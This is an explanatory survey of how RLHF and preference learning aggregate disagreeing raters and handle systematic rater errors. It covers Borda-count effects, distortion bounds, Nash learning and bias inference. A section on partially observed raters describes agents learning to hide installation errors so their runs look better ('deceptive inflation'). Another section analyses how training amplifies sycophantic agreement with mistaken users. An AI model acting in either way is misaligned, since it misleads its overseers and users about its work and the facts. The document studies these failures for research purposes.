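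Yamasaki's procedure may stop before reaching the best solution, although the training error never rises from one round to the next. The fitted curve can also have flat stretches, so two players with different ratings may be predicted to tie. Yamasaki therefore ranks players by their total predicted win probability against everyone on the list instead of by their ratings. This total suits a leaderboard, but like the classifier's score, it doesn't measure how much more people want one response than another.

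*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratings themselves without assuming a curve. The method needs an outside factor that influences choices and varies continuously over a range wide enough to offset any difference in ratings plus the noise. In preference data, this might be a payment attached to one of the answers. If people stop choosing A over B once B comes with five dollars, the gap between their ratings is worth five dollars.

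*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for collecting this kind of information directly, through people's willingness to pay or their choices between lotteries. It reports that models trained with feedback on the strength of preferences got better ratings and higher scores on preference benchmarks. In the programming example, a developer could ask people whether they would rather have the partial solution or a 20% chance of the complete one. If people choose between lotteries by expected reward, their answers would show which policy is better without any assumption about the curve.

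## What is learned when people disagree with one another?

Most preference datasets pool choices from many raters, and the reward model's input doesn't identify who made each choice. Even if every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the pooled choices generally don't follow it. The fitted reward may not match any rater's preferences, and it can rank options differently from the average of the raters' individual reward functions.

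A person's utility is their own reward function, on a scale from 0 to 1. The person prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d$ is the difference in utility. The steepness $\beta$ sets how decisive people are. It plays the same role as the temperature in the Boltzmann model and is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose there are two groups of users:

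| Response | Utility for 80% of users | Utility for 20% of users | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 |

With a steepness of 5, the larger group picks A over B 73.1% of the time and the smaller group does so 0.7% of the time. A therefore wins $0.8\times 73.1\%+0.2\times 0.7\%=58.6\%$ of comparisons, and the fitted reward ranks A first even though B has the higher average utility.

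This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. The smaller group's utility gap is five times as large as the larger group's, but it moves their choice probabilities only about twice as far from 50%.

Adding a third response, C, shows that the pooled choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. If C is worth 0.1 to the larger group and 0.5 to the smaller one, B beats C 77.0% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A would then have to beat C 82.6% of the time, but it does so only 72.0% of the time. No single set of rewards fits the results for all three pairs.

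### The Borda count

Munos and colleagues' result about average win rates applies here too. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. In its usual form, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard preference learning follows the Borda count whenever there is hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or mood, or the instructions they received.

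If everyone always picks the response they prefer, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's individual rankings. The Borda count therefore gives little weight to very strong preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The fitted reward therefore discourages the chatbot from mentioning the grants, although a minority of students badly need the information.

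The Borda count can also rank an option above one that a majority prefers. Suppose three raters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B has a higher average win rate, 70% to A's 60%, because everyone prefers B to C. If the three raters have much stronger preferences than the other two, A also has the highest average utility, but the fitted reward still ranks B first.

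The three raters could fix this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average win rate to 40% and put A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Adding a response can change how DPO ranks the others, even if nobody likes the new response best. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which DPO ranks two responses in order of average utility. Adding a third response that is neither group's favourite reverses that ranking.

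The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Without such a condition, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. If people always pick what they prefer, for example, making a minority care ten times as much can change this ranking without changing anyone's choices.

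### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the response. One version gives response $a$ a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$, and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

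where $\Phi$ is the normal curve. A second version, called categorical, spreads probability over a fixed list of scores.

Researchers tested the method in 2023 on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't indicate which criterion applied. For each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the researchers checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

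| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version scores each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution. A harmful but helpful answer scores low because its distribution is wide. The improvement came from this caution, since without it the categorical model did worse than the standard one. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them, so it shows how mixed criteria can contribute to jailbreaks but not how well the method would protect a current system.

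The method also measured the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explained. For the categorical model, this share was 63% on the helpfulness data and 53% on the harmlessness data but only 41% on the combined data, so the method detected the hidden criterion.

However, the formula treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, even though the same person judges both responses. When two responses have equal mean scores, the formula predicts an even split whatever the spread, so the model has to infer the spread from patterns across many pairs. Scoring responses by their 1st percentile gives small groups something close to a veto, which is better suited to screening out harmful answers than to settling matters of taste.

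### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the damage in the worst case. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility of policy $\pi$ across all users. The distortion of a method is

$$\sup\ \frac{\max_{\pi}U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})}$$

where the supremum covers all possible populations and the method has unlimited comparisons. If there is a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, it applies to both policies in the ratio, and the supremum also covers all reference policies and limits. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the utility they could have had. In the example with two groups, the ratio is 0.44/0.40, or 1.1.

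#### A limit for every method

If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\rho(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. The proof uses a population in which every pair splits evenly. With a steepness of 5, suppose about 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few strong preferences exactly offset the many weak ones, so every response wins half of its comparisons.

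The special response has an average utility of about 0.0247 and the others about 0.0098, a ratio of about 2.53, which is $\rho(5)$. A method given only even splits can't identify the special response, so with many responses it will almost never pick it.

If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle learn from how one person's answers relate to each other. The limit still holds for any method that, when choosing among n responses, gives a probability of at most 1/n to a response that loses to every other by majority. This includes both RLHF and Nash learning.

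#### Bounds for RLHF

Without a KL constraint, RLHF moves all its probability to the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most $\rho(\beta)^2$ and always worse than $\rho(\beta)$. For large $\beta$, it is at least about $\beta$, twice the limit. Their formulas give:

| Steepness | Chance of picking the worst response (0) over the best (1) | Limit for every method | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
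| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.00 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more decisive, because near-certain choices show little more than the order of people's preferences.

With a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. An example with a steepness of 5, adapted from the proof, shows why:

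| Response | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Win rate against popular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Suppose the popular response appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as either of the others. The plain and niche responses are then mostly compared with the popular one, and people choose niche over popular slightly more often than they choose plain over popular. The fitted reward therefore ranks niche above plain, although people prefer plain to niche 71% of the time.

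This would do no harm if the policy could produce the popular response, which has by far the highest reward. But suppose the reference policy produces the plain and niche responses equally often and never produces the popular one. The KL constraint then rules out the popular response, and if the constraint is loose enough, RLHF always produces the niche one. The niche response has an average utility of 0.030, while the plain response has 0.194, about 6.5 times as much.

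The distortion has no upper limit if developers can choose the two responses in a comparison jointly instead of drawing them independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

These results depend on comparing responses that differ greatly from what the reference policy produces. In standard RLHF, the compared responses are usually closer to what that policy produces. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad the distortion can get when both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, and have only the lower bound for RLHF without a constraint in that case.

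### Why Nash learning does better

Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, uses a preference model instead of a reward. It looks for the policy with the best win rate against its toughest rival:

$$\pi_{\text{Nash}}=\arg\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)$$

Both policies must stay within the KL limit. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method's distortion is at most $\rho(\beta)$, and that no method can guarantee less. The guarantee holds for any population, reference policy and KL limit, and for any mix of comparisons that includes every pair.

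The proof is short. The game is symmetric, so the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any allowed rival, including the policy $\pi^\star$ with the highest average utility. The logistic curve between 0 and $\beta$ lies below its tangent at zero, with slope $1/4$, and above the straight line joining its endpoints, with slope $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. Applying these bounds to each user and averaging gives

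$$0\ \le\ P(\pi_{\text{Nash}}\succ\pi^\star)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \beta\left[\tfrac14\,U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})-\ell\,U(\pi^\star)\right]$$

So $U(\pi^\star)/U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})$ is at most $1/(4\ell) = \rho(\beta)$. If users pick their worst response over their best in 1% of comparisons between the two, the steepness $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. The Nash policy then achieves at least about 43% of the highest possible average utility.

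Nash learning does better because it compares only policies that the KL limit allows. In the example with three responses, no allowed policy produces the popular response, so that response doesn't affect the result, and Nash learning chooses plain over niche. RLHF first fits one reward to all the comparisons and must then use that reward even where the fit is poor.

But Nash learning doesn't fix the example with two groups. Like RLHF, it picks A, which wins 58.6% of comparisons. The theorem limits this kind of mistake but doesn't prevent it.

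Nash learning also provides no single score for ranking answers, and if preferences form a cycle, its policy has to randomise among several responses. When there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every rival by majority, an unconstrained Nash policy always gives that response, even if 49% of people dislike it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) instead proposes a policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size, along with a softened version that trades off this proportionality against choosing the Condorcet winner.

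Average utility is itself a debatable goal. It assumes that a utility of 0.5 means the same for one person as for another, and it allows large losses for a few people if many others gain a little. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences would help the low-income students but could be dangerous in other cases.

### Can the data show who disagrees?

If developers knew which groups existed and what each wanted, they could calculate the averages directly or train a separate policy for each group. But *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that one pairwise comparison per person isn't enough to find the groups.

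Suppose each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Half the population has the weights $w$, and the other half has the exact opposite, $-w$. For two responses whose features differ by $v$, the first one wins with probability

$$\tfrac12\sigma(w\cdot v)+\tfrac12\sigma(-w\cdot v)=\tfrac12$$

Every pair splits evenly, whatever $w$ is. The data look the same if everyone is indifferent.

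Asking people to choose the best of three responses distinguishes a population that is indifferent from one split into opposed groups. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for half the population and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. If everyone were indifferent, each response would get a third of the choices. With the two opposed groups, B gets only 11.7%, because it is neither group's favourite.

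A 2012 theorem from econometrics, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to RLHF, shows that such choices determine the whole distribution of weights. One choice per person is enough if there are infinitely many people. The theorem requires linear rewards, responses whose features vary in every direction, and a distribution of weights without very heavy tails. People's types must also be independent of the questions they receive.

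Pairwise comparisons can work too if developers know which ones came from the same person. In the example, a person who prefers A to B probably also prefers B to C. About 40% of people would give both answers, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. Fully recovering one person's weights takes at least as many different comparisons as there are weights, which is impractical for a large reward model.

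Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with simulated personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate policy for each type. For the two opposed personalities, its accuracy was 52% and 55% when users chose between two options, and 58% for both when they chose among three. Training on the true types gave 76% and 77%, so adding a third option closed only a small part of the gap.

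*What Does Disagreement Mean* (2026) separates stable differences between people from the randomness in each person's answers, and points out that the statistics alone don't settle what those differences mean normatively. Raters may disagree because they have different values, because a prompt was vague, or because they like different writing styles.

### Changing the weights or the representation

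Developers who can't identify the groups can still change how the loss combines the groups' choices. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines why RLHF works well despite violating many of voting theory's basic requirements. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), Xiao and colleagues weight the Bradley-Terry loss so that only the majority's choice counts for each pair of responses. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority.

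Majority weighting puts A first in the example with five raters, in agreement with the majority. It makes matters worse in the example with two groups, because it treats A's 58.6% win rate as unanimous. The method enforces majority rule and discards the information about strength in the win rates.

Xiao and colleagues allow the reward to be any function. If the reward is restricted to a smaller class of functions, the fitted reward can violate even a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) illustrates the cause with a single rater, who gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1 and always picks the better response. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), so the rater ranks the third slightly above the second.

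If the fitted weights must have length 1, the best fit is about (1, 0.004), which ranks the third response below the second. The first response mostly determines the fit because its features differ more from the others, so misranking it would increase the loss more. Disagreement between raters has a similar effect to the length limit, because disputed comparisons penalise large weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still violate a unanimous preference, as can small neural networks with bounded weights. For linear rewards, they found that, under suitable assumptions, this cannot happen when comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space and the two responses in every pair are the same distance apart. Even then, the reward can violate a majority preference. Developers could bring their data closer to this even spread by collecting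 different comparisons or by giving rare ones more weight.

In these examples, the misranked responses are nearly identical, so choosing the wrong one loses little utility. But if a linear reward misranks two responses that differ by a small step in some direction, it also misranks responses that differ by a large step in that direction.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead penalise the fit for violating unanimous and majority preferences. On a dataset that recorded each rater's choices separately, their linear reward had 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

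Giving a reward model more features to use removes some errors but exposes others. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, much as Wills and colleagues did for DPO. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce.

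Suppose three equal groups rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If the representation can't distinguish A from C, the average win rate of the merged pair against B is 50%. A constant reward fits this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and all the loss is embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three, the embedding loss is zero, but the best reward is still constant because of the cycle. The total loss is the same in both cases.

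Dong and colleagues conclude that a representation can be too rich, and in their experiments the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. Disagreement alone can't explain why the loss would rise beyond that size, so there must be another cause, such as limited data or the bounds that the theory places on the reward. With unlimited data and no restriction on how the reward uses its features, a richer representation can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because the reward doesn't have to use the extra features.

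## What if people's mistakes are systematic?

Random mistakes fall on both sides of the truth, so they cancel out as comparisons accumulate. A mistake that raters share, such as the length bias in the earlier example, pushes every choice in the same direction, so more data makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Independent raters don't solve this if they all err in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how raters' state while they work might shift their choices, and points out that such a shift can distort the learned reward even if every label is independent.

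### Raters who see only part of what happened

An AI agent may do much of its work out of the rater's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of a run, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and chooses by the expected total reward under that belief. A learner that assumes the rater saw everything then learns how good each run looks:

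$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Here $G(s)$ is the true total reward of run $s$, $O(s)$ is what the rater sees of that run, and $B$ is the rater's belief about which run produced that observation.

In one example, the agent has to install a software package and can hide any error messages. The following numbers are illustrative. Half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, a failure with a hidden error is worth −5, and making no attempt is worth 0. If the package doesn't appear in the log, raters think it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried, so they value the run at −2.5.

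| Policy | True average reward | Average reward as raters judge it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install and show errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Don't install | 0 | −2.5 |

Training on these judgements produces an agent that hides errors. To remove the incentive, raters would have to think a hidden failure was more than 80% likely whenever they saw an empty log. A rater who knew that this agent always hides errors would think so, but raters usually label runs before anyone knows what policy training will produce.

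Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to raters than the truly best policy does, and it makes them overestimate it more. They also define overjustification, in which the learned policy makes raters underestimate it less than they underestimate the best policy, but gets a worse result. For example, an agent might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, because sceptical raters would otherwise assume it had skipped the work.

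If no policy both looks best and is truly best, then the learned policy, which is the one that looks best, must show at least one of these two faults. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The learned policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less, on average. The theorem assumes that a given run always looks the same to raters. It applies to DPO as well as to RLHF with a separate reward model.

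A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can do better, but some ambiguity may remain. In the installation example, a successful run leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. The raters' choices therefore reveal only an average of the two rewards, and a reward function that strongly favours hiding would fit those choices perfectly. Lang and colleagues tested four cases with simulated raters, and standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them. A learner that knew the raters' beliefs found it in three, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the data left the reward ambiguous.

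If the choices leave no such ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred rewards. Under that condition, the result is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results on discounting.

#### When the learner's beliefs are wrong

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a related problem in which the learner has to infer hidden states, such as what a user intends, from an imperfect model of the environment. The analysis assumes that raters choose by the Bradley-Terry model with correctly inferred states, so they make no systematic mistakes.

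With $n$ comparisons, $d$ reward features and an average belief error of $\epsilon$ per step, the error in the reward is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac dn}+\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the problem. More comparisons shrink only the first term. To halve the second, developers need to cut the belief error to a quarter, which takes a better model of the environment. Because this is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the actual error stops shrinking.

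The proof also requires the environment to be quite random, so that early errors in the learner's beliefs fade. If the observations from any two states overlap by half, then taking the same action in any two states must give distributions over next states that overlap by more than 60%. Most software commands are far more predictable than this, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

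### Options the person never considered

What a choice reveals about someone's preferences depends on which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

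Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four gridworlds where a robot had to weigh the penalty for crossing lava. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so regret is negative when the wrong assumption happens to help.

| Options the robot assumes | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only some of the person's options | Both | 0.04 |
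| The person's options and others | Both | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options and others | Both | −0.001 |
| The person's options and others | Only the robot's assumed set | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's options and others | Only the robot's assumed set | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. But in the bottom row the person may pick the least bad of several poor options, and that option may be the worst one in the robot's assumed set. When that happens, the robot infers roughly the opposite of what the person wants. The highest regret in that row was 24.7.

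A theorem in the same paper shows that these errors cancel out on average if two conditions hold. The person must make the same choice from either set of options, X or Y, and the robot must be as likely to mistake Y for X as X for Y. The theorem explains the symmetry of the first two rows, but it doesn't cover the harmful cases, in which the person would have chosen something else had they thought of it.

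RLHF comparisons largely avoid the problem because the options are the two responses on the screen. It can still arise if a rater reads only one of two long answers, since their choice then carries little information about the other.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

When people compare short clips of behaviour, most learners assume that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. When actions have predictable results, they define the regret of a clip as

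$$V^\star(\text{start})-\big[\text{rewards in the clip}+V^\star(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^\star$ is the total reward available from a state if the agent acts optimally from there on.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people prefer each clip half the time. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so with a logistic link the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

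Changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step wouldn't affect any comparison of summed rewards between clips of equal length, but it would make the robot avoid the goal forever. Under the regret model, people's choices would differ between the two rewards, because different steps would be good decisions. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to determine the best policies, but unlimited comparisons based on summed reward sometimes aren't.

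They also collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a simulated delivery van. The regret model predicted these better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. With a lot of data, both models led to nearly optimal driving, although the researchers had collected extra comparisons to help the summed-reward model. The participants had learned the van's exact rewards beforehand, which raters in real applications can't do.

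*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a reason why the wrong assumption often works. If people judge by regret and the learner assumes summed reward, the learner recovers the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. Maximising this score gives the same best policies as the true reward. But comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal an error that adds the same amount to every step's score. If each step scored 0.1 too high, an agent would gain by never finishing the task.

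The two models agree when actions have predictable results and people compare complete runs that start from the same state. The distinction therefore hardly matters for finished answers to one prompt, but it matters more for agents whose raters see extracts from a long task. Developers could also try to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests showing people extra information, training them and rewording the question.

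### How a tilt towards agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training increases it.

When a user states a false belief in a prompt, some of the reference policy's responses agree and the others correct the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward multiplies the reference policy's odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, so training increases sycophancy exactly when $m_1>m_0$. If the reference policy agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction, agreement rises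 to 41% for $\beta=1$ and 98% for $\beta=0.1$.

When the penalty is strong, only the difference in average reward matters. With unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, that difference equals

$$B=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is a random agreeing response and $y_0$ a random correction. A positive $B$ means that raters lean towards agreement, measured in log-odds.

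Log-odds and win rates can disagree about which kind of response is favored. Suppose all corrections have the same reward, and 80% of agreeing responses beat a correction 70% of the time. The other 20% are crude flattery and win 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 56% of comparisons, but $B$ is −0.24 because the flattery loses so heavily. With a very strong penalty, $\beta=10$, training slightly reduces agreement. With $\beta=1$, it raises agreement from 30% to 44%, because the policy can drop the flattery and produce more of the agreeing responses that raters like. In that case, a developer who checked only the average rewards would wrongly expect agreement to fall.

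#### When the Bradley-Terry model is false

A misspecified feedback model can break the link between $B$ and the learned reward. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing responses and two corrections in which $B$ is 0.32, but the best-fitting reward averages 0.07 lower for the agreeing responses than for the corrections. One agreeing response beats one of the corrections 98% of the time, which greatly raises the average log-odds. But Munos and colleagues showed that the best-fitting reward matches average win rates, and agreeing responses win only 48% of their comparisons with corrections.

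The error happens to reduce sycophancy in this example. If the labels "agreeing" and "correcting" were swapped, raters would lean towards correction in log-odds, but the learned reward would favour agreement.

The sign of $B$ is still a reliable guide if the reward model predicts people's choices well. If all real and predicted win rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the predictions for agreeing responses against corrections are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, the difference in average reward is at least

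$$B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If win rates are between 10% and 90% and the average error is 3 percentage points, any $B$ above 0.33 guarantees a reward for agreement. In the counterexample, the average error is about 17 points.

#### What real reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

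They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest. This supports the account of how optimisation amplifies a tilt in the reward.

It is less certain that the tilt came from raters. The experiments didn't measure $B$ in human choices, and the agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so the reward models may partly have preferred a more encouraging style. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tend to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who writes a prompt rates the answers, because that person may hold the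 mistaken belief too.

#### A penalty on agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of each agreeing response when the user's belief is false:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the flattery example with $\beta=1$, the penalty is 0.63, and it brings agreement back to 30%. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the penalized policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in KL divergence. In principle, then, the penalty removes the increase in sycophancy while changing as little else as possible.

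Shapira and colleagues proved this but didn't test it. They point to an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method can't remove sycophancy that the reference policy already has. It also requires developers to detect agreement reliably and to know which users are wrong, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Developers can't tell where to apply the penalty when they can't establish the truth themselves.

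### Can a learner infer the biases too?

Correcting a bias by hand requires knowing about it. A more ambitious approach infers people's biases and rewards together from their behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, show why this is attractive. Alice has nine days to do a tedious but important task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise becomes very confident that she doesn't care about the task, while one that allows that she may give too much weight to immediate costs never becomes confident of this.

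But good predictions don't guarantee a good explanation. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, while one that infers the real goal could easily do worse if its model of the person's plans is slightly wrong.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a stronger claim in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Suppose we had unlimited computing power and knew what a person would do in every possible situation. To work out what they want, we would still have to decide which of their actions are mistakes, because predicting a mistake perfectly doesn't identify it as one.

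#### The impossibility argument

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this difficulty into a formal argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into actions and so includes any biases. Many such pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. Alice's procrastination has at least four explanations:

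| What Alice wants | How she acts on it |
| --- | --- |
| To finish the task | She overweights today's effort |
| To do exactly what she does each day | She maximises her reward |
| To avoid exactly what she does each day | She minimises her reward |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |

Each row can match her behaviour in every possible situation, so further observation can't rule any of them out. The length-biased raters were a small example of the same problem.

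Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify the sensible one. The absurd explanations in the last three rows each need only a description of Alice's behaviour and one short rule. Any explanation has to generate her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of it. The three absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible one is probably longer, because it also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

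That last step is a plausibility argument rather than a theorem. "About as simple" also holds only up to a constant that depends on the language used for the descriptions. In a language with built-in concepts of goals and common human errors, the sensible explanation might be the shortest. But choosing that language means making an assumption about people that doesn't come from the data.

If Alice tells us that she regrets procrastinating, that alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because her statement is more behaviour and each explanation can account for it. We treat it as evidence of what she wants because we assume that people are often right about their own mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Their result rules out learning values from behaviour and simplicity alone, but it doesn't show that the necessary assumptions have to be strong or controversial.

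#### Learning biases with some help

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with a neural network. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed either that the learner knew the true reward in some tasks or that the person was close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They recommended combining data with what psychologists know about human biases.

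A known bias can even be useful. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so a learner that knows the person is optimistic can tell which reward they prefer.

Recent work tends to confirm that some assumption is necessary. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users with confirmation bias, who learn more from positive feedback than from negative. Their behaviour can look identical to that of unbiased users in an environment with differently scaled rewards, so a system that only observes users can't tell the two apart, though one that deliberately changes what users experience might be able to.

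*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of people who are still learning a task. An algorithm that assumes only that the person's average regret eventually vanishes can discover their preferred action in each situation, but not how they rank the rest. A stronger assumption, that the person becomes Boltzmann-rational, allows a bound on the error in the whole reward function. The bound depends on how often the person visits each state. The paper acknowledges that real people may not satisfy this assumption, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to estimate every action's value exactly.

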